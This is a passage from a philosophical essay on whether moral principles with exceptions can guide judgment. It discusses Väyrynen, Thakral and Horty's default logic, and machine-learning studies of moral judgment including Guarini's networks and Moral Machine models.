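Väyrynen argues that a feature can be a reason because of another feature. In his example, taken from an R.E.M. song, the prospect of wasting another year can be a reason not to go back to Rockville, even though it is a reason only because wasting a year would be bad for you. Similarly, lying can be a reason against an act even if it is one only because it betrays trust. One might object that only the betrayal counts against the act, and Väyrynen accepts that some hedged principles are false because the feature they name is not itself a reason.

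Particularists are also likely to reject the account's implication that exactly one feature makes lying a reason against an act. A hedged principle refers to *the* feature that does this, but particularists think there may be different features in different cases. Väyrynen considers the possibility that some promises bind because it is irrational to abandon one's own commitments, and others because the other person has acquired a right. He would say that "promises ought to be kept" then expresses two principles, each with its own basis. That is a good answer if the principle splits once or twice. But if it split again with every few new cases, there would be nearly as many principles as cases, and the particularist would be right.

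### Thakral's generics

Ravi Thakral argues that moral principles are *generics*, everyday generalisations such as "tigers have stripes" that do not contain a word like "all", "most" or "some". A generic does not answer the question of how many tigers have stripes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "mosquitoes have wings" with "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus". Both are true, although nearly all mosquitoes have wings and only a small minority carry the virus. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, even though most books are paperbacks. So the truth of a generic does not depend on how frequent its instances are.

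If "stealing is wrong" is a generic, it could still be true in a famine in which most thieves were starving people who did nothing wrong by taking bread. Moral generics may also differ in how many exceptions they allow. "Pleasure is good" may have fewer than "stealing is wrong", and "it is wrong to torture babies for fun" may have none, like "bishops move diagonally" in chess.

Thakral does not need a special clause for lies told to the murderer or in Diplomacy, because "lying is wrong" is the kind of sentence that can be true despite such cases. But for the same reason, the account does not explain why these lies are exceptions, and it leaves open whether the reason against lying was outweighed or absent.

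Thakral also cautions against drawing conclusions about particular cases from generics. Nobody should infer from "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" that the mosquito on their arm is carrying it. Similarly, "lying is wrong" does not by itself provide much support for the conclusion that a particular lie is wrong, because it doesn't indicate how common exceptions are. This would make generics poor tools for settling new cases. They might still be useful as guides, since people sensibly put on insect repellent because of the virus, even though most bites are harmless.

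The account may also explain why people are tempted to read moral principles as exceptionless. *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie 2013) describes a familiar dilemma for ethicists, who want to endorse both a judgment about a case and a general principle that implies the judgment is false. Lerner and Leslie suggest that people may accept "all lies are wrong" because they mistake it for the true generic "lying is wrong". If so, an ethicist can give up the universal claim and keep the principle. But not every moral generic is true. Lerner and Leslie reject the claim that sex outside a religious marriage is wrong, for example, and treat cases that don't fit it as counterexamples rather than exceptions.

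### Horty's defaults and a promise

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 for use in artificial intelligence, is a formal system for drawing conclusions that new information may overturn. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), John Horty uses it to model moral reasons. We can apply it to one of the ten broken promises, Femi's, with two facts and two defaults:

- Fact 1: Femi promised to attend a meeting.
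- Fact 2: He can save a drowning child, but only by missing the meeting.
- Default A: If Femi promised to attend, he is to attend.
- Default B: If he can save a child only by missing the meeting, he is to miss it.
- Priority: B ranks above A.

A default is *triggered* when its condition holds, so the two facts trigger both defaults. A triggered default is *defeated* if another triggered default ranks above it and has a conflicting conclusion. In a simple case like this one, we look for a consistent set that contains every triggered default except those that are defeated or that conflict with the rest of the set. There are four sets to try:

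| Defaults accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither | Fails, because nothing defeats B or conflicts with it, so B should be in the set |
| A only | Fails, because B defeats A |
| A and B | Fails, because Femi cannot both attend and miss the meeting |
| B only | Succeeds |

On Horty's account, Femi should miss the meeting. But the facts still trigger A, and he counts the condition of any triggered default as a reason. So Femi's promise is still a reason to attend, though the child's life outweighs it, as Ross would say.

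Suppose we now learn that Femi was going to the meeting to order a floodgate closed, and that without the order a village will drown. We add a default that he should attend if missing the meeting would lead to many deaths, and rank it above B. The new default defeats B, so the verdict is now that Femi should attend. Unlike ordinary deductive logic, default logic allows new premises to remove a conclusion, so it can model how people change their minds as they hear more about a broken promise.

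Excluding a default is different from outweighing it. Suppose there is no floodgate, and the organiser of the meeting has released Femi from his promise. Horty would represent this with a default whose conclusion is about another default:

- Default C: If the organiser has released Femi, default A is out of consideration.

Once A is excluded, the promise is not even a weak reason to attend. If the child is drowning, Femi should miss the meeting whether B outweighs A or C excludes it. If no child is drowning, Femi should attend unless he has been released from the promise, in which case nothing requires him to. Ranking A above B would mean that he should attend even while the child is drowning, but only if he has not been released, since the rank of an excluded default does not matter.

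We can naturally treat the Diplomacy case as exclusion, where the players' consent removes the default against lying from consideration. The murderer case could involve either exclusion or a higher-priority default, and the logic handles both readings equally well. It determines exactly what follows from the defaults, priorities and exclusions we supply. Horty also allows further defaults to settle the priorities, but those defaults need a source too.

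### Are open-ended exceptions empty?

If a principle can have unlisted exceptions, its defenders may seem able to dismiss any counterexample as one of them. Somebody could claim that whistling is wrong and call every harmless whistle an exception. Väyrynen agrees that this objection would be fatal to some accounts. For example, one might say that lying is always a reason against an act unless something prevents it from being one. This is true, but it would be just as true of whistling, and it does not help anyone recognise an exception.

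Väyrynen doubts that the vague clause could be replaced with a complete list of exceptions short enough to learn. Even a complete list would not explain why those exceptions were on it. A list can also go wrong in cases its author did not foresee. For example, a list of exceptions to the duty to keep promises would probably include promises obtained by force. But if a country threatens force to make its neighbour promise to call off an invasion, that promise does seem to bind, and the list does not explain why.

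Väyrynen therefore answers the charge of emptiness by requiring that exceptions have an explanation connected to the explanation of the rule. A harmless lie is an exception because it lacks the feature that makes other lies wrong. No feature makes whistling a reason against an act, so the hedged claim about whistling has nothing to refer to and is either false or neither true nor false.

On this reply, a hedged principle implies nothing about a particular lie until we add a view about what makes lying wrong, and Väyrynen admits that the principle alone contributes little to an explanation. Jonathan Dancy thought this was a serious problem, because people often accept a principle without knowing why it holds. He himself, for example, believed that freedom of expression is important but had no determinate sense of why. Väyrynen answers that a partial understanding may be enough for many cases.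 Someone may be confident that whatever makes free expression important applies to newspapers and universities, but be unsure whether it applies to Holocaust denial. Her judgments about newspapers can then be reliable even if her judgments about Holocaust denial are not.

This seems right, and it suggests how to tell an honest exception from an evasion. People who call a case an exception should be able to say at least part of what is missing from it. Väyrynen's account requires there to be such an explanation, but the claim that moral principles are generics does not, so defenders of that claim need another basis for the requirement.

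### Robinson on what these generalisations cannot do

Robinson accepts that generalisations with exceptions can be true, and he thinks that most moral laws, if not all, hold only other things being equal. But he objects that such laws are not moral principles, because they cannot ground anyone's obligations.

Robinson argues, against Väyrynen, that the normative basis provides the explanation and the hedged principle merely refers to that basis. Suppose that causing pain is wrong when, and because, it produces something bad in itself. Then a particular act of causing pain is wrong because it produces something bad. Here too, Robinson thinks that whatever connects producing something bad with being wrong has a better claim than the generalisation to be the moral principle.

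Lance and Little argue that their defeasible generalisations can be explanatory laws because they support inferences about a wide range of imaginary cases, and because observed instances give us reason to expect others. Robinson replies that this assumes that laws have explanatory power. Lance and Little also argue that anyone who accepts an explanation in one case must accept it in some others. Robinson agrees that if a promise explains an obligation, there will be a true generalisation about similar promises in similar circumstances, but says it does not follow that the generalisation explains the obligation.

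Väyrynen considers a similar objection, that the normative basis makes the hedged principle superfluous, and says it is at most half correct. The basis is only a property that some lies have and others lack. The principle connects this property with whether being a lie counts against an act, and without that connection the property would not explain anything systematically. Robinson can accept the connection and still ask what it consists in.

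Väyrynen's more recent work suggests another reply. Like Stamatiadis-Bréhier, he accepts unifying explanations in ethics as well as explanations that identify what brings a moral fact about. For example, exploitation can be wrong even when both sides agree to it and benefit from it. Many philosophers explain this by deriving the wrongness from something more general, such as unfairness or domination. "Lying is wrong" could also explain by unifying, even though it has exceptions.

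This will not satisfy Robinson, who wants principles to necessitate obligations. His objection succeeds against the claim that these generalisations are the source of obligation. But it does not prevent people from using them to identify what is wrong with a lie, decide whether to tell one, or justify a complaint about being deceived.

### Normal conditions and most cases

"Lying is wrong in normal conditions" differs from "most lies are wrong", though the two are easily confused. The second claim is statistical and would be false if fewer than half of all lies were wrong. Väyrynen discusses a world like that of the *Mad Max* films, in which most killings are necessary acts of self-defence. If such killings are not wrong, then "most killings are wrong" is false in that world, but "killing is wrong" can still be true, and the same principle explains both why the murders are wrong and why the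 killings in self-defence are not.

The statistical claim also depends on facts unrelated to the act being judged. If a small town hosted a large enough Diplomacy tournament, most of the lies told there that weekend could be innocent. "Most lies told here this weekend are wrong" would then be false, but a man's lie to his wife that Saturday about where their savings had gone would be no less wrong.

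If nine lies in ten are wrong, we cannot tell from that figure alone why the tenth was innocent, or whether the person who told it still had a reason not to and owes somebody an apology. People who read "normal" as "usual" lose this information, and so lack most of what they would need to judge a new kind of lie.

But Thakral is right that a person who knows only that lying is wrong in normal conditions does not know how often conditions are normal. If she has no time to find out what is unusual about her own case, it may help her to know that most lies told in situations like hers have been wrong. How much it helps depends on which situations she counts as like hers, and she needs some idea of why lying is wrong to decide which those are.

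## The view that judgement learned from cases can replace principles

Several philosophers have suggested that a sensitivity to cases, which people acquire with practice and may be unable to put into words, can replace principles in moral thinking. For example, a person who has judged many lies may be able to tell which of them a new lie resembles without knowing why lying is wrong. This view goes further than saying that people learn morality from examples, since they could be learning principles from those examples. It concerns how people reach their verdicts, so it is compatible with most views about what makes acts wrong.

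### From old cases straight to new ones

In 2005 Gilbert Harman asked whether it can be reasonable to accept a verdict on a particular act without first accepting an exceptionless principle that covers it. He counted a principle as accepted even if the person held it only tacitly. He was therefore asking whether people need principles at all, which is a harder question than whether they can state the ones they have.

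Philosophers usually describe induction as having two stages. We infer a rule from cases whose labels we know, then apply the rule to a new case. *Transduction* goes straight from the labelled cases to the new one. The term comes from Vladimir Vapnik's work in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how reliably a method can learn from data. Harman argued that transduction can be more effective than methods that first infer a generalisation, and so can be a reasonable way to form beliefs. He saw no reason why this should change when the labels are moral verdicts.

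Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, summarise the theory behind learning from cases. We describe each case by the values of certain features, so every possible case is a point in a space. A rule is any way of dividing the points into those labelled "yes" and those labelled "no". Transduction uses both the labelled points and information about which unlabelled cases have come up.

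Suppose, for example, that we score broken promises from 0 to 10 by how much harm breaking them prevented. We have only two verdicts to learn from. It was wrong to break a promise in order to avoid a shower of rain (score 1), but not wrong to break one in order to save a life (score 10). Six more cases then come up, with scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
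| Known verdict | Wrong | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Not wrong |
| Induction | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Transduction | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The inductive learner in this example looks only at the two known cases, draws a boundary halfway between them at 5.5, and applies it to the rest. The transductive learner looks at all eight cases, finds two groups separated by the widest gap, between 6 and 9, and gives every case within a group the same verdict. The two learners disagree only about the case that scored 6.

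If similar acts usually deserve the same verdict, a boundary is more likely to run through a gap than through a cluster of cases, and the transductive learner will make fewer mistakes, though she will make more if the true boundary is at 5.5. She also has less to decide, because any boundary between 6 and 9 sorts these eight cases in the same way, so she need not take a view about a promise that would score 7.

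Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, points out that part of this idea is old. Mill described inference from one case to a similar one. Russell thought that if we know only that certain men have died, we do better to infer directly that Socrates is mortal than to go through "all men are mortal", because the general claim is less likely to be true than the one about Socrates. Thagard regards the use of unlabelled cases as the new part.

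This new part has an odd consequence for ethics. Suppose the unlabelled cases had scored 6, 7, 8 and 9. The widest gap would then be between 1 and 6, and the same method would label the case that scored 6 "not wrong". The same act would get a different label because different acts came up with it. This would be absurd as an account of what makes the act wrong, since an exact copy of a wrong act is also wrong. It is less absurd as an account of what it is reasonable to believe, because the other cases are evidence about where the boundary lies, and that evidence can change while the act stays the same. Harman and Kulkarni even see this as an advantage, since transduction might explain some judgments that psychologists have taken to show that people are inconsistent or irrational.

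Judgement that does without a principle still needs assumptions. Harman and Kulkarni explain that choosing the rule that best fits the data works only if there are significant limits on which rules we consider. The theory measures those limits by how many cases the rules can *shatter*. A set of rules shatters a group of cases if, however we label the cases, one of the rules fits. The largest number of cases that the rules can shatter is their *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and his colleague Chervonenkis.

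Suppose we consider only rules that count every act below some score as wrong and every other act as not wrong. Whatever the verdict on a single case, one of these rules will fit it. But none will fit a pair of cases in which the act with the lower score is all right and the act with the higher score is wrong, so the VC dimension of these rules is 1. If we allowed every way of dividing up the scores, the VC dimension would be infinite, and our past verdicts would fit either verdict on the next case equally well. Now suppose a learner chooses the rule that best fits the data. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that, under mild conditions, the learner can be sure of getting close to the lowest error that any rule in the set achieves, given enough data and whatever the mix of cases, if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

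The transductive learner also assumes that acts close together on the scale deserve the same verdict. A particularist who put no limit on how a feature's effect could change between cases would have no reason to trust her method either. This is close to the claim that people could not learn moral words unless the cases had something in common, though a limit on the rules a learner considers may be a fact about the learner rather than the acts.

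Harman called it a difficult empirical question whether people use transduction at all, in morality or elsewhere. Thagard noted that psychologists have long taken inference from case to case seriously. On the exemplar theory of concepts, for example, people store a concept as a collection of particular instances and compare new things with those. But he knew of no theory of concept learning on which people use the cases they have yet to classify, and of no experiment showing that they can.

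The example suggests one such experiment. Two groups learn the verdicts on the cases that scored 1 and 10. One group then judges the case that scored 6 alongside cases that scored 2 to 5, and the other judges it alongside cases that scored 7 to 9. Transduction predicts that the first group will be more likely to call it wrong. Ordinary contrast effects predict the opposite, since preventing a harm of 6 looks impressive next to preventing a harm of 2. But even if the results favoured transduction, some people might have used all the cases to settle on a rule and then applied it, which is partly why Harman's question is difficult.

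Thagard also objects that Harman and Kulkarni judge methods of inference only by their reliability, when people also want to understand things. Someone who has seen many drunks can recognise another from his stagger, but to explain the stagger she needs the generalisation that people who drink a lot of alcohol lose control of their movements. In the same way, a person could use transduction from past cases to recognise wrongly broken promises reliably, and still have no idea what was wrong with them and so be unable to explain her verdicts.

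### Skill without rules

Harman claimed only that people could reasonably do without principles, but Paul Churchland (2015) argues in *Rules* that moral competence does not consist in following rules. Chimpanzees, wolves and lions live in complex social orders without a language in which to state a rule. An adult chimpanzee will scold a young one for stealing food from an infant, and may even give the food back. Churchland's Aunt Betty had a stroke that left her unable to produce or understand sentences, but she could still comfort a crying child and divide pastries fairly at lunch. He also recalls a congressman who told a television interviewer that the Ten Commandments are the foundation of morality but could then name only three of them, and he assumes that the man was decent enough anyway.

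Churchland draws the same conclusion from other skills. A basketball player can tell a novice to pass to the teammate most likely to score, but this advice does not explain how to recognise that teammate. Even if the novice memorised 10,000 rules, he could not find the right one in time to use it. Chess is slower, and programmers have written rules that let a computer play it well. But by Churchland's figures, looking ahead only four moves on each side means comparing almost a trillion sequences. A brain runs at most about a hundred cycles a second, which is too slow to compare them one at a time.

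Churchland thinks the brain instead fits new situations to *prototypes*, patterns it has built up from earlier experience. His example is a child who sees Johnny trying to sneak a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael. Within a second she sees it as theft and forms expectations about whose banana it is, how Michael will react and what she might do. She could be mistaken, since Johnny might be taking back a banana Michael had stolen from him. If she finds this out, she will fit the scene to a different prototype and see it differently.

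On this account, a moral argument is an attempt to get other people to see a case as an instance of a different prototype. In the abortion debate, one side compares the early fetus to a cluster of cells and the other compares it to a defenceless person. Each side may begin by citing a rule, but Churchland thinks this rarely settles anything, because the real disagreement is about how to classify the fetus.

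This is a plausible description of many arguments, but those arguments still contain general claims. The early fetus resembles a newborn baby in some respects and a cluster of cells in others, and the two sides disagree about which respects matter. Someone who says that the lack of a nervous system matters is making a claim about more than one fetus. Churchland's prototypes are also general, as he says, because they contain information about what cases of a certain kind are usually like. A person who has a prototype of theft and expects that theft calls for someone to step in has something close to the defeasible generalisation that theft is wrong.

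The comparison with basketball also allows for principles of another kind. No set of instructions will make someone a good player, but the rule against running with the ball is easy to state and applies to the best players as much as to beginners. Moral principles might be more like these rules than like advice on playing well. They could then be standards for judging what people do, even if nobody consults them while acting.

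David Weinberger argued in 2024 that machine learning has produced a new kind of generalisation, one that keeps the particulars that older generalisations discarded. He imagines a program that has learned to price houses from tens of thousands of recent sales. It uses the number of bedrooms, the fences, the nearest coffee shop and perhaps the local birds, and the weight of each detail may depend on many of the others. The program generalises, because it can price a house that was not among those sales. But what it has learned may be too complicated for anyone to understand, and people cannot apply it without running the program. Weinberger hopes that familiarity with such programs will make people more open to the ethics of care, a feminist approach in which people consider the details of particular relationships before general principles.

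Weinberger's program seems to keep the particulars only in the sense that its output depends on a great many details of each new house. Some methods do store every past case and compare new cases with the nearest ones. But a program that had merely memorised its past cases would be what engineers call *overfitted*, and would do badly on new houses, as Weinberger himself points out. His program still relies on a generalisation, which differs from "bigger houses cost more" in how many features it uses and how they interact.

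In Weinberger's moral example, five old friends are deciding how to split a restaurant bill. One is a billionaire. Another is short of money but proud, and may have ordered the most expensive things on the menu. Weinberger thinks their decision will be of little help to a different group of five friends next week, even if the problem has exactly the same structure. If moral cases were generally like this, neither people nor computers could learn from them, since even the house-pricing program works only because past sales are a good guide to future ones.

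### Guarini's networks

Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how people could learn the difference between right and wrong without moral rules. Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion by building small networks that classify moral cases. In each case Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description may add one of six motives, such as revenge, or one of eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. The network received each description one phrase at a time, with a kind of working memory of the earlier phrases, and was trained to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

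Guarini trained one version on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Some of the cases came from an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may also end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. Critics reply that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, whereas abortion kills.

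Guarini trained the network to reproduce the critics' verdicts. The training set included four cases of killing to gain freedom from an imposed burden, all labelled impermissible, and four of allowing someone to die for the same reason, all labelled permissible. The test set contained 33 more cases of each kind, and the network classified all 66 in line with its training. The network contained no moral rules, only a rule for adjusting its connections during training and an equation for calculating each unit's activity.

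So far this supports Dancy, but Guarini also examined how the network reached its verdicts. Given only that Jill kills Jack, it returned "impermissible". When he replaced the verb with an input new to the network and added that freedom from an imposed burden resulted, it returned "permissible". Killing therefore seems to have counted against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour, with killing outweighing freedom when both were present, which is how contributory principles work.

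A holist could reply that the two features might have separate effects when apart but form an indivisible whole when together. Guarini answered by examining the network's internal representations. The network has 24 hidden units between input and output, so it represents each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. He found that permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the points varied most. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering generally moved it towards the permissible end.

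Guarini then measured how far one case of killing to escape a burden lay from each group of cases, adjusting for how spread out each group was. It lay closer to the permissible cases, even though the network's final output for it was "impermissible". His explanation is that freedom from a burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, but killing outweighs freedom at the output. Each feature contributes in the same direction at both stages, but by a different amount. If killing to escape a burden were an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why these cases were not close to other impermissible ones, such as killing for money.

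Guarini allows that a different measure of distance might change which cases count as similar. There are also reasons to doubt how much the result shows about people. The phrases already named the morally important features, so the network never had to detect that an act was one of revenge. Detecting such features is a large part of the skill that McDowell and Churchland describe. Guarini also trained the network to classify each case before the description was complete, because this was faster and sometimes the only method that worked. That may have led the network to give each phrase a separate effect. The argument is also against a very strong form of holism. Dancy can accept that killing always counted against an act in these 326 cases, since he claims only that a feature's effect could change in some possible case.

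The networks' limited ability to revise their verdicts is a bigger problem for particularists. In his earlier simulations, Guarini found that a network could do some non-trivial classification without principles, but that reclassification was more problematic. People often revise a verdict by comparing two cases that are alike except in one respect. Thomson's readers, for instance, may start out thinking that disconnecting the violinist is permissible and abortion after rape is not. They then have to decide whether the difference between killing and allowing to die justifies treating the cases differently, and some change their minds. We could retrain a network with the opposite label for abortion, but we would be the ones deciding to change the label.

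Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, discusses a similar comparison. Jack is unsure whether he was right to break a promise, and a friend reassures him by describing a more extreme case, involving a promise that nobody should have made. The extreme case helps because it draws attention to a general consideration, that people need not keep promises they ought not to have made, and Jack can then ask whether this applies to his own promise. Guarini thinks that contributory principles, if short enough for people to reason with, are attempts to state how cases resemble each other.

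This is why he concludes that particularists may underestimate the importance of some principles. He agrees with them that an argument by analogy need not rest on a hidden exceptionless rule. But to judge whether a comparison is good, a person has to consider which similarities count and in which direction, and a claim about that also applies to other cases.

### Following a rule and fitting one

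Mallon and Nichols defend the role of rules in human moral judgment in a chapter also called *Rules*. Most people agree that it is wrong to torture prisoners of war for fun, to yank someone's hair without provocation, and to push an innocent person in front of a train to save five others. On an old and influential account, people make these judgments by working out whether the act falls under a rule they represent internally. Mallon and Nichols review recent attacks on this account and conclude that the evidence does not support eliminating rules from moral psychology.

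The train example shows why rules appeal to psychologists. Anyone who only counted lives would approve of the push, so a rule against killing is a natural explanation of why most people do not. But Churchland could say that the push resembles a prototype of murder. Both explanations fit the verdict, so we need to know what it means to follow a rule.

Suppose two college porters turn visitors away after nine o'clock. One does so because the college closes at nine. The other doesn't know the closing time, but locks the gate at nine because he then leaves to catch his bus. Both act in accordance with the rule, but only the first follows it. If the college began to close at ten, the first porter would keep the gate open later once he heard about the change, while the second would still lock it at nine as long as his bus times stayed the same.

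Following a rule does not require thinking about it. After twenty years the first porter may lock the gate out of habit, but he would still regard a gate left open at half past nine as a mistake. Churchland's evidence shows that people do not usually recite rules before acting, and may be unable to. It does not show that they lack rules of the kind this porter has. Aunt Betty had presumably learned right from wrong with the help of language long before her stroke. She lost the ability to form sentences, but not necessarily everything she had learned through them. The argument that rules take too long to apply assumes that people apply them consciously or one at a time. Guarini similarly points out that people cannot reason consciously with very long principles, but that it would take a further argument to show that the mind does not process them outside awareness.

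The animals are a better example for Churchland, since they never had a language. If a rule has to be a sentence, a chimpanzee cannot follow one. But the internal rules that psychologists propose need not be sentences in a spoken language, and it is as hard to establish whether a chimpanzee has such rules as whether a person does.

Guarini's network is harder to classify than either porter. Its verdicts fit the principle that killing counts against an act. This is not a coincidence like the time of the bus, because the word "kills" shifts the output towards "impermissible". Guarini says that such principles are implicit in the network's connections, while on the standard interpretation that Thagard reports, connections of this kind encode statistical patterns and not rules. On either description, the network had no way to detect a mistake in its own verdicts. During training the corrections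 came from labels that Guarini had chosen, and after training there were no corrections.

Guarini suggests that a second system could explicitly represent the principles implicit in the first and compare them with the first system's quick verdicts. If the two did not match, either could be wrong. People sometimes find a similar mismatch in their own views. A man who has always felt that there is nothing wrong with breaking promises to foreigners may notice that he also believes promises bind because other people rely on them, and that foreigners rely on his. His trained reactions gave him no reason to doubt himself, because they were consistent and he could have kept applying them to new foreigners indefinitely.

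## What has been found in large collections of moral judgments

Guarini chose the labels for his networks himself. Other researchers have collected verdicts from ethicists, a few hundred online volunteers and millions of visitors to a website, and have looked for regularities in them. The result may be a one-sentence rule, a formula that weights each feature of a case, or a network that sorts new cases well although nobody can say how. These all describe patterns in people's judgments, which may differ from the patterns in right and wrong acts.

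### A rule from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, write programs that derive moral principles from cases. Their website, Machine Ethics, outlines the method. They start with cases where people agree on the better action, then identify the duties at stake. A program then finds a principle that balances those duties when they conflict, and a machine can use the principle to choose and defend its actions.

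Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, describe one of the cases. A doctor has prescribed a medicine that will make a patient slightly more comfortable if he takes it at a certain time. When a machine reminds him, he doesn't want to take it. Should the machine notify the person in charge? The Andersons follow two biomedical ethicists in assuming that it should not. They treat three of the duties that Ross would have called prima facie as relevant, and score each option by how far it satisfies or violates them. Hooker and Kim illustrate this with the following scores:

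| | Not harming | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons scored variations on the case in the same way and gave the program the scores together with the correct verdicts. The program used *inductive logic programming*, a technique that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. In slightly different words, it found this principle:

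*A health-care worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty not to harm, even slightly, or severely violate the duty to do good.*

Anybody can apply this principle without a computer. Under it, a nurse should challenge a delirious patient's refusal of an antibiotic that would save his life. She has no reason under the principle to challenge the refusal if he is clear-headed and has thought about it. Nor does she have one if a confused patient refuses the medicine in the original case, since he would lose only a little comfort.

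However, people had to do much of the work before the program started. As with Guarini's networks, they had to pick out the morally important features, in this case by deciding which duties mattered and how far each option satisfied them. A nurse who can tell whether a refusal is fully autonomous has already done much of the difficult work. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* describes the Andersons' later program GenEth, which uses the same technique in other fields but also relies on ethicists' input.

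Hooker and Kim doubt that such scores would carry over to very different situations. They imagine a company that gives false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to outweigh their gains, but if there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. It is hard to see why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people profit from violating it.

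This objection assumes that we add up the scores, which the derived principle does not tell us to do. But the principle is about a single patient who is the only person to benefit, so it doesn't help with the manager either. The method also needs cases on which ethicists agree. The Andersons think machines should not decide cases on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have no choice, since doing nothing is also a decision.

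### What a readable model of the Moral Machine had missed

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when it is bound to kill somebody. It collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2020) analysed 15.2 million of them. In these dilemmas, an empty car can stay in its lane and kill one group of pedestrians or swerve and kill another. The groups are drawn from twenty kinds of character, including girls, old women, doctors, criminals and dogs, and may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal.

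The researchers began with models that anyone can read. Their "Utilitarian" model gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values in each group:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ

Here uᵢ is the value of a character of kind i, and lᵢ is the number of them in the group. The probability that a participant saves the group on the left is then:

P(left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

The probability of saving the left group is 50% if the two groups have the same value, and about 73% if the left group is worth one unit more. The name "Utilitarian" is loose, since the model can assign a higher value to an executive than to a homeless man. A "Deontological" model ignores who the characters are and subtracts one penalty from a group's score if saving it means swerving, and another if the group is crossing illegally. A "Hybrid" model combines the two.

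Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same information. It had over three thousand adjustable parameters, compared with 22 in the Hybrid model. The network did worse than the readable models when it had few choices to learn from, and better when it had many. This fits learning theory, which holds that a learner that considers fewer rules can learn from fewer cases.

The researchers then used the network to find the Hybrid model's mistakes. The obvious way to find them would be to look for dilemmas where the model's predictions differ most from people's choices, but some of those differences are flukes. In one dilemma, a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and 99.4% of the 649 participants chose to kill the people. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did. If the data y consist of a true tendency f plus noise with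 variance σ², then the expected squared gap between the data and a model g is:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

Noise widens the gap between the model and the data even where the model is right. A network trained on millions of choices smooths out much of this noise. Once the network is accurate enough, a gap between the model and the network is a better sign that the model is wrong than a gap between the model and the data.

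The largest gaps occurred when the car would kill a person crossing illegally if it stayed on course, or an animal crossing legally if it swerved. Most participants chose to swerve, but the Hybrid model often predicted that they would not, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers therefore added a separate principle that humans come before animals, along with five similar ones, such as a preference for the young over the old. In later rounds they added further comparisons and combinations of features.

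| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid after one round of additions | 76.0% |
| Hybrid after four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The total gain was only 1.2 percentage points, but disagreement among participants left little room for improvement. Always predicting the majority's answer would have been correct only 80.4% of the time, and even that figure is inflated because the same data were used to determine the majority and to score the predictions. More importantly, a formula whose every term people can read came to predict as well as the network. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) reports a similar success with non-moral choices.

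The researchers confirmed in new experiments what some of the additions had shown about people's judgments. The principle that humans come before animals made the model worse at predicting choices between criminals and animals, so the model needed a separate term for criminals. When new participants chose between a person and a dog, they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people.

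The second finding concerns children. If people simply added up values, adding an adult woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman would make no difference. It made little difference when the girl was crossing legally, but when she was crossing illegally, people penalised her side more if an adult was with her. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who may not know she is doing wrong, but not an adult. In the new experiment, three of the four differences they expected were statistically significant.

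How much illegal crossing counts against a group therefore depends on who is in it. Holists say that reasons vary in this way, but the formula accounts for the variation by adding a term for the combination. McKeever and Ridge's reply to Dancy works the same way. Such terms make the formula longer. By the fourth round it included combinations of three features, and it covers only a small artificial world in which a few facts describe each case completely.

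A readable model could still be useful to people who don't know what criteria they are using. In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues discuss clinicians who have to ration hospital beds and may unknowingly follow principles that are in no official guidance. A program trained on their decisions could reveal these principles, whether they were sound or only prejudices.

### Inside a small network

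In 2026, Goel, Das and Chopra, in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on Moral Machine choices. With two layers and about 104,000 parameters, it predicted 77.1% of the choices in dilemmas outside its training data, close to what Agrawal and colleagues achieved with a different selection of the data. A slightly larger version reached only 77.5%, which also suggests that extra complexity helps little here.

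Goel and colleagues then generated 20,000 dilemmas and estimated how much each character's presence in a group changed the probability that the network would favour that group. A pregnant woman raised it by 12 percentage points, a baby in a stroller by 11, a girl by 9 and a boy by 8. A criminal lowered it by 10 points, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. An ordinary man or woman made almost no difference.

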